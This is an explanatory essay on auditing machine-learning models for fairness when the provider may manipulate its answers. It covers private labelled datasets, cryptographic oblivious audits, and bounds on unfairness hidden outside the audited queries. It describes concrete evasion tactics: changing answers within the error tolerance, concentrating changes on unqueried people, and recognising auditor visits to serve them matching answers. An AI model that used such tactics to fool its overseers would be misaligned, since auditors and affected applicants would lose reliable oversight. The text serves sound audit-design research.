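An auditor without a second channel may still know what some of the answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who holds a private reference dataset, such as applications that experts have labelled. The auditor accuses the company of manipulation if its answers disagree with the labels more often than a set tolerance allows.

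The dataset has to be private. If the company knows the labels and the tolerance, it can look for a set of answers that is fair and agrees with the labels often enough. The paper assumes that at least one such set exists, since otherwise the auditor could call the company unfair without querying it.

Even a private dataset leaves room for manipulation, because the auditor must tolerate the mistakes an unmanipulated model would make. Suppose such a model disagrees with 15% of the labels and the auditor tolerates 20%. The company can change 5% of the model's answers without exceeding the tolerance, even if every change contradicts a label. If a third of applicants are women and the company changes only their answers, it can move women's selection rate by 15 percentage points. A larger dataset lets the auditor measure the disagreement more precisely, but the company can still change 5% of the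 answers.

Experiments on census data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities also showed that changed answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the number of labelled examples increased from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero in one of four settings, a model that recognised whether people were smiling. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models all had similar accuracy and the auditor could set a strict tolerance. In the other three settings, some of the gap could still go undetected with 5,000 examples.

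The paper also gives a formula for the probability of detection in terms of the number of queries and δ/τ, where δ is the distance from the labels to the nearest fair set of answers and τ is the tolerance. A sign error makes the formula unusable. For three queries and δ/τ = 0.8, the printed formula gives 138%, and the corrected one gives 51%. The same error invalidates the paper's lower bound on the probability of detection. For two queries and δ/τ = 0.5, the bound is 55%, but the corrected formula gives 6%. Even the corrected formula assumes that every honest model within the tolerance is equally likely, which an auditor has no obvious way to check.

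### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

A company that knows which answers the audit will count may need to change very few of them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* calculates that two changed answers can hide one percentage point of unfairness in an audit of 200 men and 200 women. An auditor who could verify answers independently and without error would have to check 311 of the 400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two.

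The paper proposes that the company first answer every query on a much longer list and commit to those answers cryptographically. The auditor then retrieves a random subset of the answers through private information retrieval, which lets someone read database entries without the database's owner learning which ones. The auditor still needs some independently verified answers to detect manipulation.

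On the COMPAS reoffending data, with race as the protected attribute, the calculated chance of detection with 50 verified answers rose from 68% to 90%. It also rose in the other six settings, often roughly doubling, but reached only 2.8% on a hate-speech dataset with a very small minority group.

The improvement depends heavily on how the paper sets up the comparison. In the ordinary audit, the company removes half of its gap, which is just enough to pass. In the hidden audit, it aims for an 80% chance of passing, so it needs a safety margin. Under the paper's formula, that margin was larger than the permitted gap in all seven settings, so the calculation assumes the company removes its gap entirely, which doubles the share of answers it changes. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of passing would change about the same share in both audits, and the auditor would be about equally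 likely to catch it.

### Differences outside the audited queries

The API and the page could also agree on every application the auditor sends and differ on the rest. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness this allows. They describe a company that changes its model after an audit, but the same calculation applies to two channels.

They assume a known, finite list of people, a single audit, and a company that can give any answer for anyone the auditor didn't query. Let N be the number of people whose answers would widen the gap if changed. These are the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other group. If the auditor makes B queries and the larger group has s people, the company can widen the gap by at least

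(N − B) / s.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the assistant forwards 40% of the men and 32% of the women. N is 6,000 rejected men plus 3,200 accepted women, or 9,200. If the auditor makes 750 queries, the company can still widen the gap by at least 84.5 percentage points, from 8 to 92.5 or more. To limit the increase to five points, the auditor would have to query 8,700 of those 9,200 people.

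The bound assumes the auditor chooses the queries that best prevent changes. But an audit of only rejected men and accepted women would be useless for estimating the gap. A random sample of 750 would include about 345 of those 9,200 people, and the gap could still increase by 88.6 points.

Verma and colleagues therefore also consider auditors whose sample must estimate the gap to within a tolerance. Their general formula doesn't apply to 750 queries, because it requires enough queries to cover every rejected woman. For samples with equal numbers of men and women and a tolerance of five points, a simpler formula gives an increase of at least 87.8 points. But it ignores the direction of the gap, so a sample that shows women 13 points ahead counts as an acceptable estimate of an 8-point gap in favour of men. If the sample must also get the direction right, the minimum increase is 88.4 points,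 almost the same as for random sampling.

In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, the company could make much smaller changes than the bounds allow. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it could change little once the auditor had made more than about 50 queries. The recruitment assistant uses a far more flexible model, so its company may be able to make larger changes.

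The bounds also don't apply to an auditor who can keep drawing fresh random applications and sending them to the page. If the company doesn't know which people the auditor will never query, it can't limit its changes to them.

### Is the second source untouched?

The Two-Source Audit Model assumes that the company doesn't adapt its page to the auditor, but the company also runs the page. If it recognised every visit from the auditor and gave the same answers there as through the API, the only differences the auditor would see would be matching errors. In the simulated case, recognising half of the checks would lower the detection rate from 92% to about 50%. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors make their visits harder to distinguish from ordinary ones, but they have no way to measure how well this works.

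Records from real users avoid part of this problem because the company made the recorded decisions before it knew an auditor would see them. Job-seekers could give the auditor their résumés and the decisions they received, much as TikTok users donated their viewing histories. The volunteers would not be a random sample, so their records couldn't establish the page's overall selection rates, but they could still reveal a difference between the channels. If they showed no difference, that would be evidence only about applicants like the volunteers.

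A second source can also mislead auditors when every channel gives the same answer. Meta's Ad Library lets the public search the advertisements on its platforms. According to a Reuters report reprinted in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), internal documents show that Meta worked to make scam ads "not findable" when Japan was considering stricter rules. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* adds that Meta deleted ads that the regulators' own searches would have found. The Blaze quotes Meta as responding that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library.

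If Meta had removed those advertisements everywhere, comparing the library with users' feeds for the same search terms would have revealed no mismatch. The results could still have made scams look rarer than they were, because the regulators had not chosen their search terms at random. A random sample of the advertisements users saw would have given a better estimate.

The second source may also be another auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers several auditors who share results, one of whom may be working with the company. Its method compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's own earlier ones, so it doesn't penalise honest auditors whose results are unusual. This requires a history of reports, which a one-off audit doesn't have.
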